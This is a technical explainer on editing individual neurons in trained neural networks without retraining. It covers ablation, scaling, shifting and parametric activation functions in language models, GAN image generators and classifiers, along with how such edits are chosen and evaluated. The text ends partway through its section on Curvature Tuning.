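# Editing individual neurons in trained neural networks without retraining

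## What a neuron is and what editing one changes

An artificial neural network is a calculation made of many small units, called neurons, connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. Afterwards, people can still change what the network does by altering a few neurons directly, for instance by switching one off or doubling its output. An early example is the sentiment neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews and found that one of its 4,096 units tracked the sentiment of the text. The network generated favourable reviews when they held that unit at 1 and mostly complaints when they held it at −1.

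Researchers have since edited neurons in image generators, image classifiers and large language models, for purposes such as correcting a fact or stopping a model from repeating itself. Fine-tuning, model editing and steering vectors can serve the same purposes. Fine-tuning continues training on new data and may change every weight. Model editing computes a change to some of the weights that is meant to alter one fact or behaviour without affecting the rest. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a whole layer's output while the model runs. Comparing neuron edits with these methods takes a little arithmetic, starting with what a single neuron computes.

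### From input to output weights

A neuron in a plain network receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant called the bias. Call this summed input x. A fixed function f, the activation function, turns x into one number, the neuron's activation h:

h = f(x)

A common choice for f is ReLU, which returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1, the weights are 1 and 1.5, and the bias is −0.5. Then x = 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3, so h = 3. If the second input were −3 instead, x would be −3 and the activation would be 0. A neuron is called silent when its activation is 0.

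The activation h affects the rest of the network only through the neuron's output weights, a list v with one number for each place the neuron feeds. The neuron contributes h·v, so the direction of its contribution is set by v and is the same for every input, while h sets the size on each input.

Large language models are transformers, in which neurons add to a shared sum called the residual stream. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one such sum, a long vector, for each token. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the stream as the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on each token separately. At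 the end, the model converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

The neurons of interest are in the MLP blocks. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) describes the output of such a block as a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. These vectors are the output weights. A model with 10 layers of 3,000 neurons each has 30,000 of these vectors. The activations differ from token to token, and only a few are large for any one token.

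Most current open models use a gated version of the block. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) proposed several, among them SwiGLU, which according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) is now standard in models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights instead of one. Writing r for the stream after normalisation (a rescaling that keeps its size in bounds), the activation is

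h = f(w_gate · r) × (w_in · r)

where the dot means: multiply matching entries and add up. In SwiGLU, f is the Swish function, x times the logistic function of x. It is a smooth relative of ReLU which dips slightly below zero for moderately negative x.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron's activation, because it is a product, can be strongly negative, which a ReLU neuron's never is. If the gate sum is 2 and the other sum is −1.5, Swish gives about 1.76 and the activation is about −2.64. The neuron then subtracts its output weights from the stream, though on another token it may add them. Gerstner and Schütze also note that flipping the signs of both w_in and v leaves the neuron's behavior unchanged. Whether training makes a neuron's "on" direction positive or negative is therefore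 arbitrary, and the sign of an edit can be interpreted only together with the output weights.

The term "neuron" is also somewhat ambiguous. In a transformer, it means one coordinate of a block's hidden layer, before multiplication by the output matrix, and not a coordinate of the block's output. Arora and colleagues call the hidden coordinates a privileged basis because the activation function acts on each of them separately, so there is some reason to expect training to align useful quantities with single coordinates. That reason does not apply to the output coordinates, because the output matrix mixes the hidden coordinates together.

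### Four edits

Ablation replaces the activation with a number that doesn't depend on the input. Zero ablation sets h′ = 0, where h′ is the activation after the edit. Mean ablation sets h′ to the neuron's average activation over some dataset. Suppose a neuron's activation stays near 4. Zeroing it removes any information carried by its variation, but also shifts the stream by about −4v on every input, which may put the stream outside the range the later layers received in training. Arora and colleagues mention this risk of out-of-distribution activations for zero ablation. Mean ablation also removes the variation but keeps the constant part.

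Scaling multiplies the activation by a coefficient:

h′ = a·h

A value of a between 0 and 1 shrinks the neuron's contribution, a value above 1 increases it, and a negative value reverses its direction. Setting a = 0 is the same as zero ablation.

A shift adds a constant:

h′ = h + b

In *Your AI, On a Dial*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) edited one neuron in each of five language models to make the models more or less likely to recommend buying a stock. They applied the edit at every token of the prompt and reply.

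Finally, one can replace the activation function itself, so that h′ = g(x) for some new function g with adjustable parameters. Such a g is a parametric activation function. A simple member of the family is

g(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b

This formula contains the other edits as special cases. It is scaling when b = 0 and a shift when a = 1. When a = 0, the neuron outputs the constant b whatever the input. This covers zero ablation (b = 0), mean ablation (b equal to the average activation) and the edit to the sentiment neuron, which Radford and colleagues held at 1 or −1. Other choices of g produce edits that no choice of a and b can. For example, min(ReLU(x), c) caps the activation at c, and ReLU(x − t) keeps the output at zero until x passes a threshold t.

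The main practical difference between scaling and shifting is which inputs they affect. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0, so multiplying it by a changes nothing. Shifting adds b whatever the value of x, so it affects every input, including those where the neuron contributed nothing to the output. Scaling is therefore the natural edit for a neuron that responds to the right inputs but too strongly. Shifting suits cases where the goal is to push the output in one direction across all inputs.

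In gated neurons, Swish is rarely exactly 0, so "silent" means "close to zero". Adding a constant b to the finished activation shifts it by b. Adding b to the scaled gate output instead gives (a·f(w_gate · r) + b) × (w_in · r) = a·h + b·(w_in · r), so the added amount varies with the input and can change sign. The effect of a shift also depends on the sign of h. Adding 2 changes the activation of −2.64 from the earlier example to −0.64, which weakens the neuron's effect, but adding 2 to a positive h strengthens it. Scaling by 2 strengthens the effect in both cases.

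### A worked example

Suppose a model without normalisation chooses between two words, A and B, and the two coordinates of its residual stream are their logits. All other components together contribute (1, 2), which favours B. One neuron has activation 3 and output weights (0.5, −0.2), so it adds 3 × (0.5, −0.2) = (1.5, −0.6). The stream becomes (2.5, 1.4), and A is ahead by 1.1. Softmax gives A the probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's lead over B. For d = 1.1, that is 0.75.

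| Edit | Activation | Added to the stream | Logits of A and B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | (1.5, −0.6) | (2.5, 1.4) | 0.75 |
| Neuron at zero | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 0.27 |
| Scaled by −0.8 | −2.4 | (−1.2, 0.48) | (−0.2, 2.48) | 0.06 |
| Shifted by 2 | 5 | (2.5, −1) | (3.5, 1) | 0.92 |

Zeroing the neuron leaves the decision to the rest of the network, while inverting it makes the neuron push against A. The coefficient −0.8 comes from *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to a neuron in one of Google's Gemma 4 models.

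On another token, the rest of the network again supplies (1, 2), but the neuron's activation is zero. The probability of A is 0.27, and multiplying the activation by any coefficient leaves it unchanged. Shifting the activation by 2 raises the probability to 0.60, so the model now chooses A even though the neuron was inactive before the edit.

### Weight changes and steering vectors

In the example it makes no difference whether one multiplies the activation by −0.8 or multiplies the output weights by −0.8. This holds generally, because (a·h)·v = h·(a·v). Collect the output weights of all the neurons in a block as the columns of one matrix W, the output matrix. Scaling neuron n is the same as scaling column n of W, or in symbols

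W′ = W + (a − 1)·v_n·e_nᵀ

where v_n is the neuron's column and e_n is a vector with 1 in place n and 0 everywhere else. The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all of its columns are multiples of a single vector. (Here all but one of them are zero.) An engineer can therefore store the scaled column in the model file and run the model with no extra machinery. Lazaridis and colleagues released their edited models in this form.

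Adding a constant b to a neuron's activation h adds the fixed vector b·v to the block's output, where v is the neuron's output weights, since (h + b)·v = h·v + b·v. This is a steering vector in the direction of v. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise treat adding any fixed vector to a layer's output as a change to the layer's bias. Many transformers have no bias in their MLP blocks, so a permanent shift needs either a new bias vector or a small piece of code that adds the constant at run time. Park and colleagues took the second approach.

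Xu and colleagues treat steering vectors, fine-tuning and LoRA as different ways of changing the weights and bias of one linear layer. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and limits the change in a matrix to a low rank r. Neuron edits fit the same scheme. In the table below, the block has k neurons and the stream has d coordinates.

| Method | Change to the block's output | Depends on the input? | Numbers to choose |
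|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling neuron n | (a − 1)·h_n·v_n | Yes, through h_n | 1 |
| Shifting neuron n | b·v_n | No | 1 |
| Steering vector s | s | No | d |
| LoRA on the output matrix | B·A·h | Yes | r·(k + d) |
| Fine-tuning the output matrix and bias | ΔW·h + Δbias | Yes | k·d + d |

With 14,000 neurons and 4,000 stream coordinates, the last row comes to about 56 million numbers for one matrix in one layer, and full fine-tuning changes all the other matrices too. A neuron edit has one number per neuron, plus the choice of neuron. Such a small edit is easy to inspect and undo, but it is also severely restricted. A scaled neuron can push the stream only along the direction it learned in training, and only in proportion to its activation, whose trigger was also learned in training. If no neuron in the model combines the right trigger with the right direction, scaling one neuron cannot create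 that combination. LoRA with r = 1 also makes a rank-one change, but it can learn both the direction and the trigger.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares a small change to the vector entering a gated MLP block with small changes to the block's three weight matrices, such as fine-tuning makes. To a first approximation, the two effects have the same form, except that changing the output matrix adds a term, ΔW times the hidden activations, which has no counterpart when only the block's input changes. Scaling a neuron produces exactly this term. One should therefore not expect steering the residual stream before an MLP block to reproduce the effect of scaling one of its neurons, but an adjustment after the block can do so if its size may vary with the input.

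Adila and colleagues also show that the equivalence has limits in the other direction. An MLP block's output joins a stream that carries its own earlier contents past the block unchanged. Changing the output matrix affects only what the block adds. Their preferred kind of steering acts on the sum, old contents included. Each can produce functions that the other cannot, and a neuron edit falls on the side of the weight change: at the moment it acts, everything else in the stream goes by untouched. (Later layers do respond to the altered stream, and they respond nonlinearly. The identities above are exact for the output of one block and promise nothing simple about the final text.)

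Steering vectors can also be the starting point for weight edits. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts them into rank-one weight changes for individual components that feed the residual stream, aiming to make the edit depend on the input and to give each component its own edit strength.

### What "without retraining" covers

None of the edits above trains the original weights further. The edits still require choosing coefficients, and some ways of choosing them resemble training more than others.

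The simplest method is to set the neurons' values by hand. Radford and colleagues picked 1 and −1, the two ends of the unit's range. *LM-Debugger* (2022) gives a later example with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Keyword searches for "terrible, mediocre, boring" and "spacious, superb, delicious" found neurons whose output weights promote such words. The experimenters chose five or six neurons for each sentiment, switched them on, and let the model continue Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. The tone matched the chosen neurons in all the continuations shown, though each was only ten tokens long.

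A search tries many values, or many neurons, and keeps whatever works best. Lazaridis and colleagues tried zeroing, weakening, strengthening and inverting candidate neurons and counted how often the edited model fell into a repetition loop. Park and colleagues measured how a model's leaning changed as they varied b, then chose the b that gave the leaning they wanted.

The third possibility is to fit the coefficients by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, while keeping every original weight frozen. Adila and colleagues describe several methods of this kind (ReFT, LoFiT and JoLA), which train interventions on activations using an ordinary fine-tuning loss. Their own method trains 0.04% as many numbers as the model has parameters, and its accuracy is, on average, within 0.2 to 0.9% of full fine-tuning. This report counts an edit as "without retraining" if the original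 weights receive no gradient updates. That definition is narrow, and one could reasonably call these methods training, since they need data, a loss and an optimiser, and can overfit. Writing a scaled column into the model file afterwards still meets the definition, because the stored weights are changed by multiplication rather than by an optimiser.

### Finding candidates: gradient times activation

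A large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, so switching them off one at a time to see how the output changes is slow. Most studies therefore begin with an attribution score, an estimate of how much each neuron contributed to a given output.

The usual score comes from a first-order approximation. Let m be the quantity of interest, say the log-probability of some word, and let g be its gradient with respect to the neuron's activation, meaning the rate at which m changes as h changes. If h changes by a small amount δ, then m changes by about δ·g. Zeroing the neuron means δ = −h, so

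change in m from zeroing ≈ −h·g

The product h·g therefore estimates the neuron's contribution, summed over token positions if there are several. Lazaridis and colleagues rank neurons by −h·g, with the repeated token of a loop as the target. A strongly negative value marks a neuron that supports the loop, since zeroing the neuron should lower that token's probability. One forward pass and one backward pass are enough to compute the scores for all neurons.

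The same reasoning gives estimates for the other edits. Scaling by a factor a means δ = (a − 1)·h, so the estimate is (a − 1)·h·g, and neurons that matter for zeroing also matter for scaling. Shifting by b means δ = b, so the estimate is b·g, which doesn't depend on the activation. Park and colleagues wanted a shift, so they screened neurons by the gradient alone. A neuron with zero activation scores 0 on gradient times activation but may still be an excellent neuron to shift.

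The worked example shows how rough the approximation can be. With the log-probability of A as m, the gradient at h = 3 is 0.7 × (1 − 0.75), or about 0.175, so the score predicts that zeroing the neuron will lower m by 0.52. The true drop is 1.03. For the shift of 2, the score overestimates the change, predicting a rise of 0.35 when the actual rise is 0.21. Both errors occur because the log-probability flattens out as A becomes more certain, while the score assumes a constant slope. If m is instead the difference between the two logits, the predicted drop from zeroing is 2.1, which is exactly right because the logits in this toy model are linear in h. In real models, many layers follow the neuron, and the logits are not linear in h. Some studies reduce the error with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the path from a baseline to the actual activation. Others accept the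 error and use the ranking to choose which neurons to test with real edits.

### Neurons that respond to several things

An attribution score measures a neuron's effect on particular inputs. It can show that a neuron pushed towards word A on a hundred test sentences, but not what the neuron does on other text. This matters because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so an edit aimed at one also affects the others. Suppose the neuron in the worked example also reaches an activation of 3 in recipes, where it helps to choose between two different words. Inverting it to suppress A will also affect that choice, and tests that contain no recipes will not reveal this.

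Gerstner and Schütze summarise the dispute over how serious the problem is. Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that single neurons do not stand for single concepts in image models that perform well. Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation called superposition, in which networks represent concepts as directions in activation space that are not at right angles to one another. Each concept then corresponds to a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in several concepts. If this is right, the neuron is the wrong unit to edit, and it would be better to look for the directions, for example with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that extracts directions from the activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) took a middle position, that concepts correspond to small sets of neurons, sometimes only one.

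The sentiment neuron looks like such a case. When Radford and colleagues classified film reviews as positive or negative, a simple threshold on that neuron alone was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. But theirs was a single-layer recurrent network trained only on product reviews, for which sentiment is about the most useful thing to track. The result is not a reason to expect such a clean neuron for every trait in a general-purpose model. Arora and colleagues have nonetheless questioned the general pessimism about neurons, with evidence from Llama 3.1 8B, and the question seems open. Polysemanticity is a reason to check every edited neuron for side effects, but it doesn't mean that the edit must fail.

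### Three questions for every case

Testing whether an edit worked requires at least a comparison of the model's output before and after. The test should also include a matched random control, which applies the same edit to the same number of randomly chosen neurons, because almost any disturbance of a model changes its output somewhat. If editing random neurons works as well as editing the chosen ones, the edit may still be useful, but the method of choosing neurons contributed nothing. Radford and colleagues printed a handful of random samples for each setting, but they didn't count how many had the intended sentiment or try editing any other unit. They remarked that the negative reviews sometimes contain positive sentences, and one of the printed complaints opens with "Great little item". The samples clearly show an effect, but its size is unknown.

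An edit needs to be tested on held-out inputs, ones that played no part in choosing it, because a search over thousands of neurons and several coefficients will find something that works on the inputs searched, if only by luck. The test is stronger when the held-out inputs differ more from those used in the search. A new random seed for the same prompt is a weak test, a paraphrase is stronger, and a new task is stronger still.

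The test set can easily influence which neuron is chosen. Park and colleagues divided their 427 stocks into two groups, set the constant b on one group and measured on the other how far the model's leaning was from its target. With the best neuron in the model Qwen3-8B, the leaning missed the target by only 0.038 on a scale from −1 (always sell) to 1 (always buy). This is a held-out result for the value of b but not quite for the choice of neuron, because they picked the neuron that did best on the second group, which makes it look slightly better than it is.

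To check what else an edit changed, researchers usually run a set of standard benchmarks before and after it. Park and colleagues used seven, five general and two financial, and compared the edited models with the originals item by item at three moderate settings of the dial. They found no systematic loss, but a polysemantic neuron may have another function that no benchmark tests.

The strength of an edit also matters. Xu and colleagues measured preference and utility in two language models as they increased the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and direct weight changes. Preference was how much more probable the model made an answer with the desired trait than a matched answer without it. They estimated utility from the total probability of the two answers, because a model that works properly should give one or the other. Preference rose roughly in a straight line at first and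 then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength grew in either direction. Their explanation is that a strong edit moves activations out of the region where training placed them, and later layers cannot handle them. They did not test edits to single neurons, but scaling a neuron is a rank-one weight change and shifting one is adding a steering vector, so the same trade-off probably applies. A report that a neuron edit had no side effects therefore means little unless it also gives the strength tested.

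## Replacing activation functions in an image generator

The effect of an edit to an image generator is easy to see by comparing the images before and after. Pavlov (2025), in *Controlling the image generation process with parametric activation functions*, presented a tool that lets a user replace the activation functions in selected layers of a trained generator with parametric ones, then adjust the coefficients while watching the image change. The trained weights stay the same.

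The tool works on StyleGAN2, which produces faces, and BigGAN, which produces images of a requested category of object or animal. Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn a list of random numbers, called the latent vector, into an image that a second network cannot distinguish from a real photograph.

Most layers of such a generator are convolutional. A neuron in a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of a grid, so it has one activation per position. These activations form a feature map, a coarse picture of where the neuron is active. Papers on image generators usually call such a neuron a unit or a feature.

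Pavlov's edits apply to whole layers, not to single neurons. A typical StyleGAN2 layer has 512 feature maps of 16 × 16 positions, and there one choice of coefficients governs 131,072 activations. (Curvature Tuning, the subject of the next section, goes further and changes one coefficient in every activation function of a network.)

### The four functions

In the formulas below, σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 for very negative x to 1 for very positive x. The first function is

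SinLU(x) = (x + a·sin(b·x))·σ(x)

The coefficient a sets the height of the sine wave and b sets its frequency. When a = 0, the wave disappears and the function is Swish. With large coefficients, the activation no longer grows steadily with the input. For example, if a = 5 and b = 4, raising x from 3 to 3.4 raises the activation from 0.3 to 7.4. Pavlov warns that high settings produce unpredictable results, though these may suit someone making abstract images.

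ReLUN(x) = min(max(0, x), n)

Here n is a cap on the activation. The slope between 0 and n is always 1, although Pavlov's text describes n as controlling the angle of the function. *Trainable Activations for Image Classification* (Pishchik, 2023), which proposed this function, also treats n as the maximum value. With n = 1, activations of 3 and 30 both become 1, so later layers receive the same value for a strong response and a very strong one.

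ShiLU(x) = a·ReLU(x) + b

This combines the scaling (by a) and shifting (by b) from the previous section. Pishchik intended the network to learn both coefficients during training, but in Pavlov's tool the user sets them by hand after training.

The last function is a polynomial in σ(x):

f(x) = (w₀ + w₁·σ(x) + w₂·σ(x)² + … + wₙ·σ(x)ⁿ) / (√2)ⁿ

The coefficient w₀ sets the output for very negative inputs, and the others set how much each power of σ(x) adds as x rises. Pavlov also writes the sum without the constant, starting at w₁. The formula comes from a 2019 paper by Gottemukkula that has since been retracted.

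The table gives the output of each function for three inputs, with one arbitrary choice of coefficients.

| Function | Coefficients | x = −2 | x = 1 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| SinLU | a = 1, b = 3 | −0.21 | 0.83 | 9.01 |
| ReLUN | n = 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| ShiLU | a = 0.5, b = 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Polynomial, n = 3 | all 1 | 0.40 | 0.94 | 1.41 |

None of these functions can exactly reproduce the original. StyleGAN's generator uses leaky ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. ShiLU with a = 1 and b = 0 is plain ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero. Replacing the function therefore changes the network even before the user adjusts any coefficient.

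### Why the layer matters

StyleGAN2 has a mapping network followed by a generator network. When Pavlov replaced activation functions in the mapping network, the structure of the face changed. In the generator network, replacements in early layers affected both structure and style, while replacements in late layers caused simpler changes, such as altering the overall colour.

The design of the original StyleGAN explains most of this. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) used an eight-layer mapping network to convert the latent vector into a second vector, w. The generator starts from the same learned constant for every image, so everything that distinguishes one face from another comes through w, apart from random noise for details such as the placement of hairs. At each convolutional layer, a learned transformation turns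 w into a "style", a set of numbers that rescale the feature maps. Each style rescales a feature map by the same amount at every position, so it can change the pose or lighting of the whole picture coherently.

An edit in the mapping network changes w, and therefore the styles at every layer, including the early ones that determine the layout of the face. Karras and colleagues showed what different layers control by generating two faces and copying some of one face's styles to the other. Styles from the coarsest layers (4 × 4 and 8 × 8 positions) carried over pose, face shape, general hairstyle and glasses. Styles from the middle layers carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. Styles from the finest layers (64 × 64 positions and above) mainly carried over the colour scheme and fine texture.

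This also explains why editing late generator layers changes mostly colour. Earlier layers have already determined where the eyes and mouth go, and few convolutions remain that could move them. StyleGAN2 also produces the final picture by adding up images from successive resolutions, so editing a late layer leaves the earlier images unchanged.

An edit to the mapping network changes only w, which is an input to the generator. If the new w stays close to the vectors that occurred in training, the unmodified generator should still produce a plausible face. An edit inside the generator can produce activations that no w would produce in the original network. Such edits would probably stop producing realistic faces sooner, although Pavlov did not measure this.

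Edits in several layers compound, and Pavlov notes that the result can be far from the original network. Suppose ShiLU replaces plain ReLU in three consecutive layers, with a = 1.5 and b = 0 in each. Apart from the effect of biases and noise, the signal leaving the third layer is about 3.4 (1.5³) times as large as before. The original StyleGAN would have removed this growth, because it normalised every feature map to a fixed mean and variance. Karras, Laine and colleagues dropped that step in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) because it caused blob-like artifacts. StyleGAN2 instead rescales the weights, on the assumption that the incoming activations have a standard deviation of 1. An edited layer breaks this assumption, and nothing downstream corrects it. Shifts and caps compound less predictably, since they also change which of the next layer's inputs are negative.

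### What did not work

The polynomials gave poor results when used in more than two layers, and small changes in their coefficients changed the image a lot. Pavlov kept the coefficients near 1 (0.5 to 1.5 according to the text, 0.8 to 1.2 according to a caption). He does not explain the poor results, but the formula suggests a reason. With every coefficient at 1 and n = 3, inputs of 5 and 10 give 1.40 and 1.41, so the function discards nearly all information about how strongly a neuron responded. After two or three such layers, little information may be left for generating the image.

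The edits also changed BigGAN's images, but with less variation than in StyleGAN2's. The examples with SinLU and ReLUN come from a single layer with randomly chosen coefficients, so they show that the edits can change an image but provide little evidence that a user can control how it changes.

The more basic problem is that the tool offers no way to single out a feature. A user who wants to remove a pair of glasses is not told which layer, function or coefficient to change. Pavlov says the process is largely trial and error and suits incidental exploration better than guided generation. He hopes that people who play with the tool will come to understand how a network's parts affect its output, but he has not run a user study to test this. The paper also does not report a measure of image quality or a count of successful edits.

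### GAN Dissection: units with names

Seven years earlier, *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) had shown how to target particular objects. The researchers used Progressive GANs, a predecessor of StyleGAN, trained on photographs of scenes such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms. They first looked for units whose feature maps matched objects. A separate network marked which pixels in each generated image showed a tree, a table or any of more than 300 other object classes. For each unit, the researchers enlarged the feature map to the size of the image, marked the positions above a threshold, and divided the area where the marks and the object overlapped by the total area that either covered. A perfect match scores 1. One unit in a dining-room generator scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewing angle.

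People often agreed with the automatic labels when they looked at the same kind of evidence. For 201 of the 512 units in one layer of a living-room generator, at least half of the human labellers used the same word. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of these units, and most raters judged 149 of those labels accurate.

A unit that is active wherever there are trees does not necessarily cause trees, so Bau and colleagues also switched units off and on. They switched units off by setting their activations to zero (zero ablation), and on by setting them to a constant typical of the object. They measured a set's effect as the area of the object with the units on minus the area with them off. Objects usually depended on more than one unit, and there were too many possible sets to test them all. They therefore gave each unit a strength between 0 and 1, optimised all the strengths together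 by gradient descent with a penalty on large values, and kept the highest-ranked units. As a result, the published edits mostly change 20 of the 512 units, even though the labels belong to single units.

Switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were hard to remove from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always contains it. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also reports that when tree units were removed in church scenes, walls and windows that no earlier version of the picture had shown appeared where the trees had been.

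Switching units on worked only in suitable places. Setting twenty door units to a constant produced a door on a building, with a size and style that matched the building, but the same change produced nothing in the sky or on a tree. Later layers evidently suppressed the signal there, though Bau and colleagues could not say how. This is a warning for neuron edits in general, because the effect of a fixed change to an activation depends on activity in the rest of the network.

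The best-tested edit in the paper repaired faulty images. A person could identify 20 units associated with visible artifacts in about ten minutes by looking through the images that most activated each unit. Bau and colleagues ablated these units and compared the resulting images with real photographs using the Fréchet Inception Distance, for which lower is better. They also asked people whether the edited images looked more realistic than the originals.

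| Edit | Distance from real photographs | People preferring the edited image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | n/a |
| 20 artifact units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Ablating 20 random units as a control had essentially no effect, which makes this result convincing. However, the distances come from 10,000 images selected because the artifact units were highly active in them, so the improvement over all of the generator's images would presumably be smaller.

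### Network Bending: groups without names

In *Network Bending*, Broad, Leymarie and Grierson (2021) grouped units without labels, because artists may not want a list of ordinary objects, and a standard labelling network may recognise nothing in a generator trained on somebody's own drawings. For each layer, they trained a small network to summarise a feature map in ten numbers, then clustered units whose maps had similar spatial patterns. This reduced 5,056 feature maps in the StyleGAN2 face generator to 68 clusters. The user chooses a cluster and applies a fixed transformation to all its maps. The transformation may multiply the activations, use a threshold to turn each one into 0 or 1, or edit the map as a picture, such as by rotating, shrinking or thickening it.

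Some clusters turned out to have clear effects:

- Multiplying one in the first layer by −1 removed the facial features.
- Ablating one in a middle layer removed the eyes, and the generator filled the gap with skin.
- Thickening the maps of another enlarged the nose.
- Multiplying one in layer 15 of 16 by 0.1 drained the colour from the image, which fits Pavlov's later observation about late layers.

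The user learns what a cluster does by trying it, but its effect is specific enough that the user can then reuse it as a control. Because the edit changes the network rather than a single latent vector, it affects every face generated afterwards.

Broad and colleagues also argue that ablation alone is a poor guide to what units do, because networks contain much redundancy. In a church generator, ablating one cluster barely changed the picture, but multiplying it by 5 removed the trees and exposed the building behind them. They present this as an objection to GAN Dissection, which they say examines only individual features. That is not quite fair, because Bau and colleagues had removed trees by ablating sets of 20 units. The results may differ because of how each team chose its units. Bau's team selected units for their effect on trees, while Broad's grouped them by the shape of their feature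 maps and could easily have left important tree units in another cluster. Still, the example shows that scaling a unit can be useful even when ablating it has little effect, so screening neurons only by switching them off can miss useful ones.

Of the three approaches, only GAN Dissection lets a user start with a named target, and it needs a labelling network that can recognize that target. Network Bending takes some preparation for each generator, then gives the user a few dozen controls to explore. Pavlov's tool needs no preparation, but its controls are less precise as a result. Some of its functions make edits that the other two approaches don't include, such as capping activations, and these functions could mathematically be applied to a single unit or a cluster. Capping only the units for trees, for example, would be a more precise experiment than capping a whole layer.

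### Newer generators

GANs are no longer the leading image generators. Most newer systems are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. *Explainability-in-Action* (Abuzuraiq and Pasquier, 2025) extended network bending to diffusion models, where a user can also choose the steps at which a transformation applies. *AttentionBender* (Cole and Grierson, 2026) worked with video models built from transformers and altered attention patterns rather than neurons. It rotated, shifted and resized the maps that link words of the prompt to parts of the picture.

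*Real-Time AttentionBender* (Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson, 2026) presents the closest successor to Pavlov's tool, an interface for live control of the open video model Wan, down to individual neurons. Wan's smaller version has 30 transformer blocks with about 8,960 hidden neurons each, or roughly 269,000 in all. The user can multiply the activations of a chosen neuron or range of neurons, clamp low activations, or add noise, and can limit the edit to certain blocks and diffusion steps. The video runs at about 15 frames per second on one graphics card.

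The effects again depend on depth. Cole and colleagues found that noise added to all hidden neurons in the first ten blocks disturbed coarse shapes, while the same amount in the last ten disturbed fine detail. Tripling the activations of different ranges of neurons in the first ten blocks produced different compositions from the same prompt. These examples involve whole ranges of neurons, so they do not show that any single neuron has a visible effect. The method also has no labelling step, and a user has far more neurons to try than in any of the GANs. A later section describes how researchers have located neurons in diffusion models for a narrower purpose, to stop the models from copying training images.

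Live video also has a problem that still images do not. To save computation, the model reuses stored results from earlier frames, which can weaken an edit made partway through a clip. Clearing the stored results makes the edit visible, but the video then stays coherent for less time. Cole and colleagues plan to map which ranges of neurons affect which aspects of the picture, and to study how artists use the tool.

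## Changing one coefficient in every activation function

An image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, produces nothing a user could judge by eye, but its accuracy on labelled pictures can guide the choice of coefficients instead. *Curvature Tuning* (Hu, Gamba and Balestriero, NeurIPS 2025) replaces every ReLU in a trained classifier with a smooth function whose shape depends on one number, β, shared by all the neurons. The weights don't change. A second version, which is a rather different kind of edit, gives each neuron its own coefficients and trains them.

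### Flat pieces and joints

A ReLU network is a piecewise linear function. As long as no neuron switches between silent and active, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. When a neuron switches, the slope changes. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

The function ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1) is flat below 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and then falls with slope −1. Changing the second neuron's output weight from −2 to −3 makes the last slope −2, and changing its bias from −1 to −1.5 moves the corner at x = 1 to x = 1.5. Fine-tuning makes many such changes at once, but none of them rounds off a corner.

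With two or more inputs, the joints are lines or surfaces that divide the input space into regions. The decision boundary, where the classifier is undecided between two classes, is then made of flat pieces that meet at corners. Hu and colleagues argue that changing the activation functions can curve this boundary and that changing the weights alone cannot. This is strictly true but less important than it sounds, because many short pieces can follow a curve as closely as needed. Their illustration uses a network with a hidden width of seven, whose pieces are long enough to see, but a large classifier has far more of them.

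### The formula

The replacement function is

φ(x) = c·x·σ(βx/(1 − β)) + (1 − c)·(1 − β)·ln(1 + e^(x/(1 − β)))

where σ is the logistic function, β lies between 0 and 1, and c sets the mix of the two terms. ReLU picks the larger of 0 and x. The first term softens the picking: it is a weighted average of 0 and x, with weight σ(βx/(1 − β)) on x. The second term, a function called SoftPlus, is a smooth stand-in for the maximum itself.

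An average of two numbers cannot exceed the larger one, so the first term on its own lies below ReLU. SoftPlus lies above it. Either alone would shift the average activation, and the shift could build up from layer to layer. Hu and colleagues therefore set c = 0.5, so that the two errors offset each other. (The cancellation is close when β is near 1 and gets rougher as β falls.)

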